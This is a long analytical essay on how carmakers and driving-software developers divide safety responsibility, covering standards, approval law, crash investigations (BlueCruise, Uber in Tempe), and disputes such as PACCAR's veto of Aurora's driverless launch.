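The safety case brings the results together. *DEIS* (2021), a paper from a research project on dependable industrial systems, describes how this can work in a supply chain. Each supplier writes an argument for its own component, with claims, evidence and an explanation of how the evidence supports the claims. The manufacturer then combines these into an argument for the whole system. The project developed a common digital format so that software can do part of this work. For example, if the developer's argument depended on a certain braking delay, the software could flag a car with a longer one, provided somebody had recorded the figure.

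*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends using assurance cases to check for missing assumptions. An assessor can ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about how people will use the vehicle, and whether the supplier has considered how its component will fit into it. This goes further than confirming that both firms followed a standard, because a firm can do every required analysis and still miss an assumption.

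### The development interface agreement

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), partly governs how firms divide the work. Its clause on "interfaces within distributed developments" covers the process from choosing a supplier to an agreement on production, operation, service and decommissioning. The main document is the development interface agreement, in which the two firms record their safety duties to each other.

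According to slides from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, each firm should name a safety manager, and the agreement should set out each firm's activities, the people or departments responsible, the documents and information to exchange, the safety targets, and the tools and processes the firms will use. Frese and colleagues add practical terms for each document, such as the delivery date and whether the manufacturer receives a copy or may only read it at the supplier's offices. The firms also agree whether the manufacturer will approve a document, review it in full or only spot-check it.

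Frese works for Ford. The paper's example is a driver assistance system with a camera, a radar, a processing computer, the brakes and the engine. Several suppliers build these parts, and the manufacturer is responsible for the overall system. Each company has its own schedule, but one company often cannot finish a document until another has finished its own. For instance, a supplier needs the manufacturer's safety goals before it can work out its detailed requirements. The paper proposes a shared way of tracking all these documents, and the team tried this method successfully in pilot projects.

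An agreement of this kind is useful because it gives named people specific tasks. But it mostly assigns documents and activities, so both firms can deliver everything on time without anyone having asked about the half-second delay. Its value also depends on how closely the manufacturer checks the supplier's work. Frese and colleagues recommend comparing each of the manufacturer's safety requirements with the supplier's version, then spot-checking selected examples of the more detailed work. Spot checks suit conventional software, where a few well-written modules are a fair sign of how the supplier works. They reveal less about a learned model, whose behaviour in a rare scene depends on whether the training data contained anything similar.

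*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), an interview study with people in the industry, found that they struggled to define success in contracts for such models. The firms improve the model in repeated rounds and discover together, during development, the conditions in which it has to work. Suppliers have traditionally shown development details only in joint on-site reviews, to protect their intellectual property. Manufacturers therefore want closer partnerships and may pay extra for joint teams. The study concludes that the firms come to share responsibility for quality assurance, although the manufacturer must still exercise due diligence.

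When two firms share responsibility for safety, both could check everything, or each could rely on the other to have checked, as in the double moral hazard described in the previous section. Joint teams reduce that danger by letting the partners see each other's work, which probably helps more than adding another clause to the contract.

### Parts built on assumed conditions

A developer that sells one driving model to many brands cannot wait for each brand's brake data before it starts work. ISO 26262 has a concept for this, the "safety element out of context", which is a part that a supplier develops for assumed conditions of use instead of a known vehicle. The guidelines in part 10 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, explain the concept. Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262* gives the example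 of circuit designs for driver assistance chips, whose makers do not fully know the final application when they deliver them.

Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes what the supplier must document. The supplier records assumptions of use, such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms that the rest of the vehicle must provide, and other assumptions about electrical connections, communication and the physical environment. A safety manual then explains how the manufacturer must integrate, configure, test and validate the part. Intertek has a commercial interest in the method because it certifies products, but the method is sensible.

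In the braking example, the developer could write that its model is suitable at 110 km/h only if the car can stop within 80 metres of recognition, delay included. If the car travels at speed *v*, slows at rate *a* and has a delay *t*, the condition is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 80 metres.

The heavier car slows by 5 metres per second every second, so with a half-second delay it would need about 109 metres to stop from 110 km/h. Its manufacturer could fit better brakes, pay the developer for earlier recognition, or limit the system to 90 km/h, at which the car needs 75 metres. The condition assigns the checking to the firm that knows the brakes and gives it a number to check against.

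The method fails when nobody writes the assumption down. For example, a developer may not think to mention that it trained its model mostly on images from cameras mounted at the height of a saloon car's windscreen, and a manufacturer may fit the cameras to a van without thinking to ask. The gap is then in the safety manual instead of the contract. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examined the difficulties of applying the idea among several firms when the standard was new, and named distributing safety work along the supply chain as one of the challenges.

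Huawei's driving system is in 62 models, so a change to one assumption could require 26 brands to run 62 checks in total. Some of those brands have far fewer software engineers than Huawei.

### What the newer standards add for learned software

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driving model can cause a crash with every part working as designed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address issues specific to machine learning, including this kind of hazard. It recommended that the standard allow machine learning only inside individual components. It argued that if one learned system handles everything from camera image to steering command, engineers can no longer use most system safety techniques, because these depend on examining the parts. The industry has not followed this advice. The Wayve prototypes from Stellantis, for example, use a single model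 to drive two very different cars.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning safety when nothing has broken but the system performs poorly or does not understand the scene well enough. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, ISO 26262 had assumed fairly simple safety functions that adapt little to the situation, and engineers developed the newer standard because driving systems no longer fit this description. Under ISO 21448, engineers fix or exclude known scenes in which the system behaves dangerously, and search for unknown ones. Both firms can help with the search, because the developer knows where the model tends to fail and the manufacturer may know more about where its customers drive and how they misuse the system.

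ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles and complements the other two. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which engineers should derive safety requirements for the AI, including the safety requirements already given to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it will face, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. To cover those weaknesses, an alliance has to get crash and near-miss reports to the developer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the focus of safety work shifts as a result from the code to the data and the tools.

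*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also identifies a gap that matters a great deal when two firms are involved. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already followed the two older standards to translate the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but the paper argues that this translation is not available for Level 3 systems.

An example shows why the translation is hard. Suppose an alliance will accept one crash into a stopped vehicle per 100 million kilometres, and its cars encounter a stopped vehicle once every 10,000 kilometres. They will have 10,000 encounters in that distance and can crash in only one. The developer promises that its model will miss at most 1 stopped vehicle in 100, and the manufacturer promises the same for its separate emergency braking. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same vehicle at most once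 in 10,000 encounters, and the alliance will meet its target.

But suppose both systems use the same camera, and the emergency braking fails in half of the scenes where the model fails. The model still misses 100 vehicles in 10,000, and the emergency braking now misses 50 of those. The alliance has 50 crashes instead of one, although both firms have kept their promises. Neither firm can discover this by testing only its own system, so somebody has to test the two together on scenes where one of them has already failed.

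UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, with an independent assessment. The safety case must address many listed hazards and common mistakes, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate. The company must also keep measuring whether the safety case's assumptions hold on the road. These requirements should make it harder to overlook a shared camera, but they do not settle which of two firms must look for one. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it was not written for the Level 2 systems that most alliances sell today.

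### Whom the law treats as the manufacturer

Approval law is much less flexible than the engineering standards about who is in charge. Under the EU's main vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, the manufacturer is responsible for all aspects of the approval and for making sure that the cars produced match the approved type, even if it does not take part in every stage of design and construction. A company that buys a complete driving system and puts its own name on the approval is therefore responsible to the approval authority for the developer's work too.

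Two United Nations regulations, which the EU, Japan and many other countries apply, cover driving systems. Regulation 157 has allowed Level 3 lane keeping since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. Under both, the authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety processes and tests the car. Regulation 157 also requires the manufacturer to have suitable arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts and clear interfaces, so that the suppliers' safety management meets the same requirements. This nearly makes a good interface agreement a condition of approval. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case, and scheduled the vote on it for June 2026.

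The EU's AI Act exempts vehicles covered by the approval law from most of its duties for high-risk AI. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A developer of driving software therefore has to look mainly to vehicle law, which is directed at the manufacturer.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. That entity can be the software developer rather than the company that built the vehicle's body. The government has not yet brought the full scheme into force.

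The United States does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them. The NTSB describes one of the newer standards, which from September 2029 will require most new light vehicles to brake automatically to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. The standard covers integration without mentioning it, because the test is done on the finished car. A manufacturer fails if a good model and good brakes do not work together, whoever supplied them.

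### The BlueCruise crashes

The two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise show what can go wrong when one company is clearly in charge of integration. BlueCruise is not the kind of alliance between a manufacturer and a developer discussed here. In its account of the technology, the NTSB singles out only one outside contribution, detailed map data from an unnamed third party.

Both crashes happened at night. The Ford in San Antonio hit the stopped Honda at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70. The Ford in Philadelphia was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both crashes, the NTSB found no record that the Ford's driver or the system had braked or steered.

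BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The company told investigators that the sensors are more likely to misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car at long range, and that sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. That concern is reasonable, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit, so a driver who had seen the car slow for stopped traffic in town could easily have expected it to do the same on a motorway.

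Automatic emergency braking was meant to be a further safeguard. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 13 metres away, but its confidence in the detection was too low to trigger braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, so this option did not cause the crashes, but the board considered it a risk because it removes a protection when drivers may be paying less attention.

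The car could also read speed limits from signs and maps and adjust its cruising speed. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use this function, and those who did could set it to as much as 20 mph above the limit. The Ford in Philadelphia was going faster than that, so investigators inferred that the function was off.

These design choices made one another worse. If BlueCruise had held the car to the 45 mph limit, the cruise control could have responded to stationary vehicles. A car braking at 7 m/s² also stops in about 29 metres from 45 mph, compared with 75 metres from 72.4 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the warning and emergency braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. Switching on the speed function alone might not have been enough, because at its most permissive setting the car could still have approached at 65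 mph.

In San Antonio, the board listed two contributing factors besides the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance: the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was impaired by alcohol. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by a phone, and alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. The contributing factors were the driver's speeding and Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed management with BlueCruise.

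In letters of April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent its six new recommendations to three recipients:

| Recipient | New recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including how safety functions should work together and the maximum speed for using them |
| NHTSA | Require automatic crash notification, better data recording and more effective driver monitoring |
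| Ford | Improve driver monitoring, and in new vehicles require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and set suitable speed tolerances |

None of the board's recommendations went to a supplier. The board treated Ford as responsible for how the functions worked together, and the government as responsible for the lack of common rules. It found no comprehensive federal guidelines or industry best practices for Level 2 systems, because the Department of Transportation's automated vehicle policy covered only Levels 3 to 5. Two US testing organisations had even rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

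The crashes count against the idea that incomplete contracts explain most neglected integration work. Ford could have made speed assistance compulsory or narrowed its 20 mph tolerance without a developer's permission, but it chose to leave these decisions to drivers. Two crashes cannot show whether alliances do better or worse on average, but they show that putting a single company in charge is not enough to prevent this neglect. It did make clear who should receive the recommendations.

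### The Uber crash in a Volvo

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 involved two firms, Uber and Volvo. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted its own experimental driving system to a 2017 Volvo XC90. The car, with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what each firm's technology did, or could have done.

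Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay its response for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms, and not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

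The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. All of Volvo's driver assistance functions, including these two, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The seat-belt tensioners and airbags stayed active. Volvo had enabled Uber to design the test car this way, and both companies gave the NTSB the same two reasons for switching the functions off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's if it received both.

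Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

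Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, slightly above the pedestrian function's intended limit of 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, independently recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. It seems likely that Volvo's system would at least have made the crash less severe.

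The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber's poor safety culture also contributed, because it had led to inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's systems without replacing their full capabilities. It made six recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none to Volvo.

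The NTSB's findings suggest that the board looked to the firm that had put the final combination on the road, which was the manufacturer in Philadelphia and the developer in Tempe. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame or liability, and US law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority over the brakes in which circumstances. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on. The systems' apparent incompatibility was therefore an integration problem that the two firms could solve together.

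That partly fits the ownership theory. Uber controlled the driving software, but it needed Volvo's help with some of the neglected work, such as matching the software to another company's radar and brakes. But the theory predicts neglect mainly of repairs with a moderate value, and a second system able to brake for pedestrians was probably worth far more than the work of changing a radar frequency and setting a priority rule for the brakes. Uber also neglected work that was entirely its own, such as checking whether operators were using their phones. It already had cameras facing them, but its supervisors rarely watched the recordings, though no contract with Volvo prevented this. Poor management therefore explains at least as much of the Tempe crash as the boundary between the two firms does.

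## Who decides on launch, updates and the end of a partnership

Uber and Volvo eventually agreed on how to keep both of their braking systems active in one car. When a manufacturer and a developer cannot agree on whether a vehicle is safe enough, the outcome depends on what each can block. The manufacturer can refuse to supply vehicles for a launch, the developer can refuse to write an update, and either can end the partnership. If the contract does not cover the dispute, the firm with the residual control right over the disputed asset should decide.

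### PACCAR's objection to Aurora's launch

On 1 May 2025, Aurora announced that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. It used two trucks from PACCAR, which makes Kenworths and Peterbilts. On some trips an observer rode in the back.

Aurora made the launch decision itself. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, published shortly before the launch, describes a Safety Review Board of the company's senior leaders that examines the remaining risks and gives the final sign-off. Truck makers help Aurora define the requirements and interfaces between truck and driving system, but they have no vote in the release process the report describes.

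On 16 May, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR had asked Aurora to put someone behind the wheel because the trucks PACCAR supplied contained "certain prototype parts". He did not say which ones. Aurora cited more than 6,000 driverless miles and a safety case covering nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. It considered the person unnecessary but complied, moving the observer from the back seat to the front.

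Aurora's numbers average about 270 tests per requirement, which may be plenty to show that the software responds correctly to a fault. But they don't directly address PACCAR's concern about how often a prototype part breaks. Estimating that depends mostly on how long similar parts have run. Even if the trucks had no serious failure in 6,000 miles, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures occur less than once every 2,000 miles. PACCAR probably knew more about its own parts than Aurora did, but it has not published any evidence about them.

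PACCAR did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025). Two days before Urmson's post, the short seller Bleecker Street Research alleged that Aurora lacked PACCAR's permission to commercialise the trucks and that PACCAR expected the technology to take longer. Aurora declined to comment on this. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the allegation is weak evidence by itself, but PACCAR's request shows that the two firms had not settled the question before the launch.

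### What the veto protected

The observer most obviously protects other road users, but that depends on what the observer was allowed to do. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle, and that the Aurora Driver, the company's driving system, would remain responsible for everything, including pulling over. But Insurance Journal reported that the person could intervene if needed. If a prototype steering part fails, for example, an observer who may take the wheel is a much better backup than one who may only watch.

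Aurora writes a separate safety case for each way of using a truck. If a human supervises, the case includes claims about that person's training and ability to control the vehicle. Aurora drops those claims when it removes the human. Neither version fits well when someone sits in the driver's seat but is not supposed to drive.

The request also protected PACCAR and kept it in charge of when its trucks go driverless. PACCAR's name is on the truck, so a fatal crash in the first weeks of driverless service would have hurt the company whatever the cause. These motives are compatible with a sincere concern about safety, and nothing the companies have published shows how much each one mattered.

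PACCAR's later behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right either. On 28 July 2026 its chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company had "no plans to take the driver out", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). Fourteen months seems long for replacing a few parts, which might suggest a broader reluctance, but PACCAR's factory-built platform for automated trucks was not yet in production, so the original reason may still have applied. However, Atlas Energy Solutions runs Peterbilts without anyone in the cab on private roads in the Permian Basin oilfields, using a driving system from another developer, Kodiak. PACCAR therefore does not object to all driverless use of its trucks, and the risk to the public seems to matter to it.

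Kodiak may soon provide a better test. It plans to operate without an observer on the public road between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). If it uses PACCAR trucks, PACCAR will have to decide whether to object again.

The veto burdened Aurora but did little harm to the public, because the Aurora Driver went on driving and kept any safety advantage it has over human drivers. Aurora thinks that advantage is large. It simulated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 on the Dallas–Houston route and reported that its system would have prevented all 29 in which it could have been driving the truck that started the collision. Even if Aurora is right, an observer in the front seat would not have changed that advantage.

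### How far Aurora escaped by buying other trucks

The cost of the observers depended on the size of the fleet. If each truck needed three observers to cover its shifts, at $80,000 a year each, observers for two trucks would cost $480,000 a year, a small price for keeping an important partner. Observers for 200 trucks would cost $48 million a year, and Aurora's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2 million.

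Trucking Dive reported that by late 2025 Aurora had passed 100,000 miles that it counted as driverless, and quoted Urmson's plan for a new fleet that could run "without a partner requested observer". The new trucks were the LT Series from International Motors, another established truck maker. According to a company announcement republished by the Arizona Technology Council (2025), Aurora was already testing them on a closed track and planned to complete a safety case for them before dropping the observer in the second quarter of 2026.

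The launch came slightly late, on 22 July. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora bought the trucks and had Roush Industries, an engineering company, fit them with the driving system. A roadside specialist sometimes rides in the back on longer routes, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor observes the driving. Only a handful of the 25 trucks Aurora was running that month were Internationals, though it planned to have about 200 trucks by the end of the year. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then.

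International's role seems to be small. In FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, Aurora says the fleet is based on the International truck and that Aurora "will perform all necessary upfit for driverless operations". Transport Topics lists only PACCAR and Volvo's autonomous-truck unit as Aurora's partners for factory-built trucks. International also has its own partner for automated trucks, Aurora's competitor PlusAI.

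Neither of these accounts identifies the legal manufacturer of the finished truck. Under US law, International certifies the truck it sells, but a company that substantially alters a new vehicle before its first retail sale must certify it again. Alterations made after a buyer has purchased the vehicle for its own use need no new certificate, although a repair business may not knowingly disable safety equipment that the standards require. Since Aurora bought the trucks before refitting them, International's certificate probably still covers the base vehicle, and possibly nobody has certified the truck as refitted. That may change when Aurora starts selling trucks to customers, which it expects to do in 2027, because Roush or Aurora would then be altering them before their first retail sale.

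Buying other trucks therefore freed Aurora from PACCAR's veto but gave it more work and more responsibility. A driverless truck needs backup steering, braking and power, because no human can take over when one of these fails. Aurora's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to investors, warns that the company depends on suppliers to install the driving system and "the necessary redundancies". The value of the vehicles on its books rose from $42 million to $106 million in the first half of 2026. If PACCAR had doubts about prototype parts in a truck it had helped adapt, similar questions are fair about parts that a third company has added to a truck whose maker apparently stayed out of the project. Aurora answers such questions with its safety case, which its own board approves.

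Aurora's independence from PACCAR may also be temporary. Aurora plans for customers to eventually own the trucks and pay for the driving by the mile, so it needs manufacturers to build trucks in volume. One customer, Hirschbach, has signed a preliminary agreement to buy 500. Urmson told investors in July that PACCAR and Aurora were still "jointly defining the path" to installing Aurora's third-generation hardware on PACCAR's assembly lines, as reported in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). PACCAR could use its veto again over that installation, but Aurora's position will be stronger because it can now run trucks without PACCAR. Volvo, meanwhile, plans to run its factory-built trucks without drivers from early 2027.

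Some states also have a veto, because a company needs a state permit whichever manufacturer supplies its trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test automated trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules.

PACCAR got its way in 2025, but it may not have owned the trucks in dispute, because Aurora intended to own or lease its early trucks. PACCAR's power probably came from the trucks Aurora hoped to get from it later. Urmson's explanation supports this, since he called partnerships critical to Aurora's long-term strategy and did not mention any contractual right. The ownership theory predicts that the firm controlling the relevant asset will prevail, so the case fits the theory only if that asset is PACCAR's future production. The case fits the idea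 of a relational contract at least as well.

### Mobileye and Tesla

A supplier usually has less power over a launch than PACCAR had. Mobileye supplied the camera-based vision technology for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance system. The two companies split publicly in 2016 and have given incompatible accounts of why.

Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said the company broke with Tesla because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). He said Autopilot was not designed to handle every possible crash situation, and that Tesla sent mixed messages by boasting about the system while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In a securities filing described in Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016), Mobileye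 said it had raised concerns about hands-free use in discussions going back to May 2015, and that Elon Musk had then promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla launched Autopilot later that year, and it allowed hands-free driving.

Tesla gave business reasons for the split and came to accuse Mobileye of what economists call hold-up. When Mobileye announced the split in July 2016, Tesla said its supplier could not keep pace with its product changes. In September, a Tesla spokeswoman quoted in Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016) said that Mobileye had learned of Tesla's plan to use its own vision system and "attempted to force Tesla to discontinue this development". She said Mobileye also wanted more money and a place in Tesla's future hardware. When Tesla refused, Mobileye ended hardware support for future platforms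 and gave safety as the reason.

The order of events doesn't decide between them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Mobileye begins raising concerns about hands-free driving, by its own account |
| Late 2015 | Tesla launches Autopilot |
| January 2016 | Tesla says it is modifying the system, after videos of drivers misusing it |
| May 2016 | A Model S on Autopilot hits a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing its driver |
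| July 2016 | Mobileye announces the split |
| 11 September 2016 | Tesla announces stricter limits for drivers who ignore warnings |
| 14–16 September 2016 | Both companies give their fuller accounts |

Mobileye made its safety argument publicly only after a death had made Autopilot a liability for its suppliers. That weakens its account somewhat, though a supplier has good reasons to keep complaints about a customer private. Reuters could not verify that the 2015 exchanges took place, and Mobileye declined to provide evidence beyond its filing. Tesla gave no evidence for the alleged pressure over price either. Emails and minutes from 2015 would show whether Mobileye warned Tesla, and its commercial offers from 2016 would show whether it tried to use its position. It may have done both, because with 27 carmakers as customers and about 70% of the collision detection market, it had both a reputation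 and sales to protect.

Whatever the companies' motives, the concern about hands-free driving was sound. The NTSB concluded in 2017 that Autopilot's design had contributed to the Florida crash by letting the driver disengage for long periods. Even if everything in its filing is true, Mobileye could not stop Tesla from allowing hands-free driving, because Tesla designed the rules for the driver and controlled the updates. Mobileye could refuse to supply the next generation of cars, but that would not protect people already driving the current one. It said at the time that it would keep supporting the Tesla cars that used its technology. Withdrawing that support would have been its strongest threat, but also the most dangerous to carry out.

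A supplier that wants more say has to negotiate for it before the launch. For example, it could sell its vision system only for cars that require hands on the wheel, and keep the right to suspend new deliveries if the manufacturer changes that requirement. Unlike a promise of careful engineering, this condition is easy to check, because anyone can test it by letting go of the steering wheel.

### Who can change the software in a sold vehicle

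An over-the-air update can change how a car brakes years after its owner bought it. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to have a system for managing such updates. An authority certifies this system for up to three years at a time. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Suppose a developer has retrained its model to recognise stopped lorries sooner. Before the update goes out, the manufacturer has to establish which cars it suits, which other systems in the car it could affect, and whether it changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer also has to record the software version, tell the owner about the update, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car with its previous software or in a safe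 state.

All of these duties fall on the manufacturer, although in this example only the developer understands the change. The developer may say that the new version only improves recognition, and a manufacturer that cannot inspect the model can do little except test the car again or accept the developer's claim. The regulation helps by requiring the manufacturer to ask about the change, but it does not give the manufacturer the means to evaluate the answer.

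China tightened its rules in February 2025. Carmakers must file updates with the industry ministry before releasing them, and updates to automated driving at Level 3 and above need the ministry's approval. The United States does not require government approval for updates or new cars.

The firm with legal responsibility may not have technical control. A car accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, so only the company that holds the signing key can install software. The manufacturer can also change the conditions in which the developer's model works. If a brake software update adds 0.2 seconds of delay, a car at 110 km/h needs another 6 metres to stop, and the driving model may never have been tested with that delay. Aurora tries to catch such changes by tracking the versions of the truck maker's electronic control units along with its own software, and it installs only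 combinations it has tested and approved. An alliance that sells cars to the public needs the same checks and a duty on each firm to tell the other about its changes.

Requiring both firms to approve every update reduces the risk of new faults but delays repairs to old ones. Suppose a known fault causes one crash per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet drives 100 million kilometres a month with the system on. Six weeks of extra checks would allow 1.5 more crashes on average. If an unchecked update had a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that caused 20 crashes before anyone repaired it, skipping the checks would cause one crash on average, so releasing the update immediately would be slightly safer. At a 10% chance, the average would rise to two crashes, and waiting would be safer.

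The firms often have a third option, which is to switch off the affected function until the repair is ready. The contract could let either firm do this alone and require both to approve anything that changes how the car drives. Vetoes can discourage investment, but that risk seems tolerable for a temporary shutdown, since the firm that orders it also annoys its own customers. Drivers may have come to rely on the function, so they need a clear warning before it is switched off.

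### Cariad and Bosch divide the software

Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, and the supplier Bosch formed their Automated Driving Alliance in 2022. *Volkswagen to end Bosch automated driving alliance* (Vimal, 2026) summarises a report in the German newspaper *Bild* that the alliance employed more than 1,000 experts and that Volkswagen put about €1.5 billion into it. By June 2026 Volkswagen had decided that the technology was not competitive and that buying an existing system would save almost €1 billion of planned investment between 2027 and 2031.

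In the joint announcement on 1 July, CARIAD (2026) described a successful conclusion to the alliance, with a finished Level 2 system ready for production. But according to press reports cited in newmobility.news' *VW and Bosch end Automated Driving Alliance (ADA)* (2026), Volkswagen and Cariad terminated a contract that was meant to run until the end of 2029. Volkswagen reportedly doubted that the alliance could reach Level 3 quickly enough. Both accounts can be true if the firms finished the Level 2 system and gave up on Level 3.

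Both firms keep the software, with access to the intellectual property and data they created together, and each will develop it further on its own. This avoids the worst outcome in the ownership example, in which neither could use its work without the other's consent. Such an arrangement is easier with software than with a printing press or a coal mine, because both firms can have a copy.

The first Volkswagen with this technology, the ID.EVERY1, goes into production in 2027, after the alliance has ended. If owners drive these cars for 15 years, those built in 2027 will need support until 2042. Even the original contract would have covered only the first two or three of those years. The announcement does not specify who will maintain the cars' software. Volkswagen is responsible for the cars under approval law, and Cariad should be able to maintain the software with its own copy and its own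 engineers.

When each firm has its own copy of the software, one may not learn of a fault the other finds. Suppose that in 2029 Bosch discovers that the shared software fails to detect stopped lorries in low sun, and repairs the version it sells to other carmakers. Cariad's version probably has the same fault, but Cariad learns of it only if Bosch tells it or if the fault shows up in Cariad's own cars. The public terms cover access to what the firms made together during the alliance, but not faults that one of them discovers afterwards.

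When firms decide on repairs separately, they also duplicate some and never make others. If a repair costs $6 million and is worth $10 million to each firm, both will make it, wasting $6 million on the duplicate. If it is worth only $5 million to each, neither will make it, even though it is worth $10 million to them together. A short agreement to report safety faults to each other and share the cost of repairing them would solve much of this, but it would have to stay in force as long as the cars last.

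Volkswagen has already chosen Wayve for its next system, according to *Bericht* (2026), a German news item that relies on a *Spiegel* report citing three insiders. WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026) adds that about 1,200 Cariad employees are to integrate Wayve's software into hardware developed with Bosch. Had Volkswagen chosen Nvidia, an outside company would have developed the whole system. Keeping the integration in-house should make it easier for Volkswagen to check the software and to replace Wayve if it has to. But Cariad is cutting 1,000 of its more than 4,000 jobs, and it will have to maintain the older system while it builds the new one. It is too early to say whether the older system will suffer.

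Since 2022, EU consumer law has required anyone who sells a product with digital elements to a consumer to ensure that the buyer receives the updates needed to keep it working as promised, for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect them. The law sets no fixed period, but for a car it could be many years. The seller of a car is often a dealer, who cannot write the updates and has to rely on the manufacturer, which may in turn rely on a former partner. Liability law determines who pays if a later update causes an injury or never arrives.

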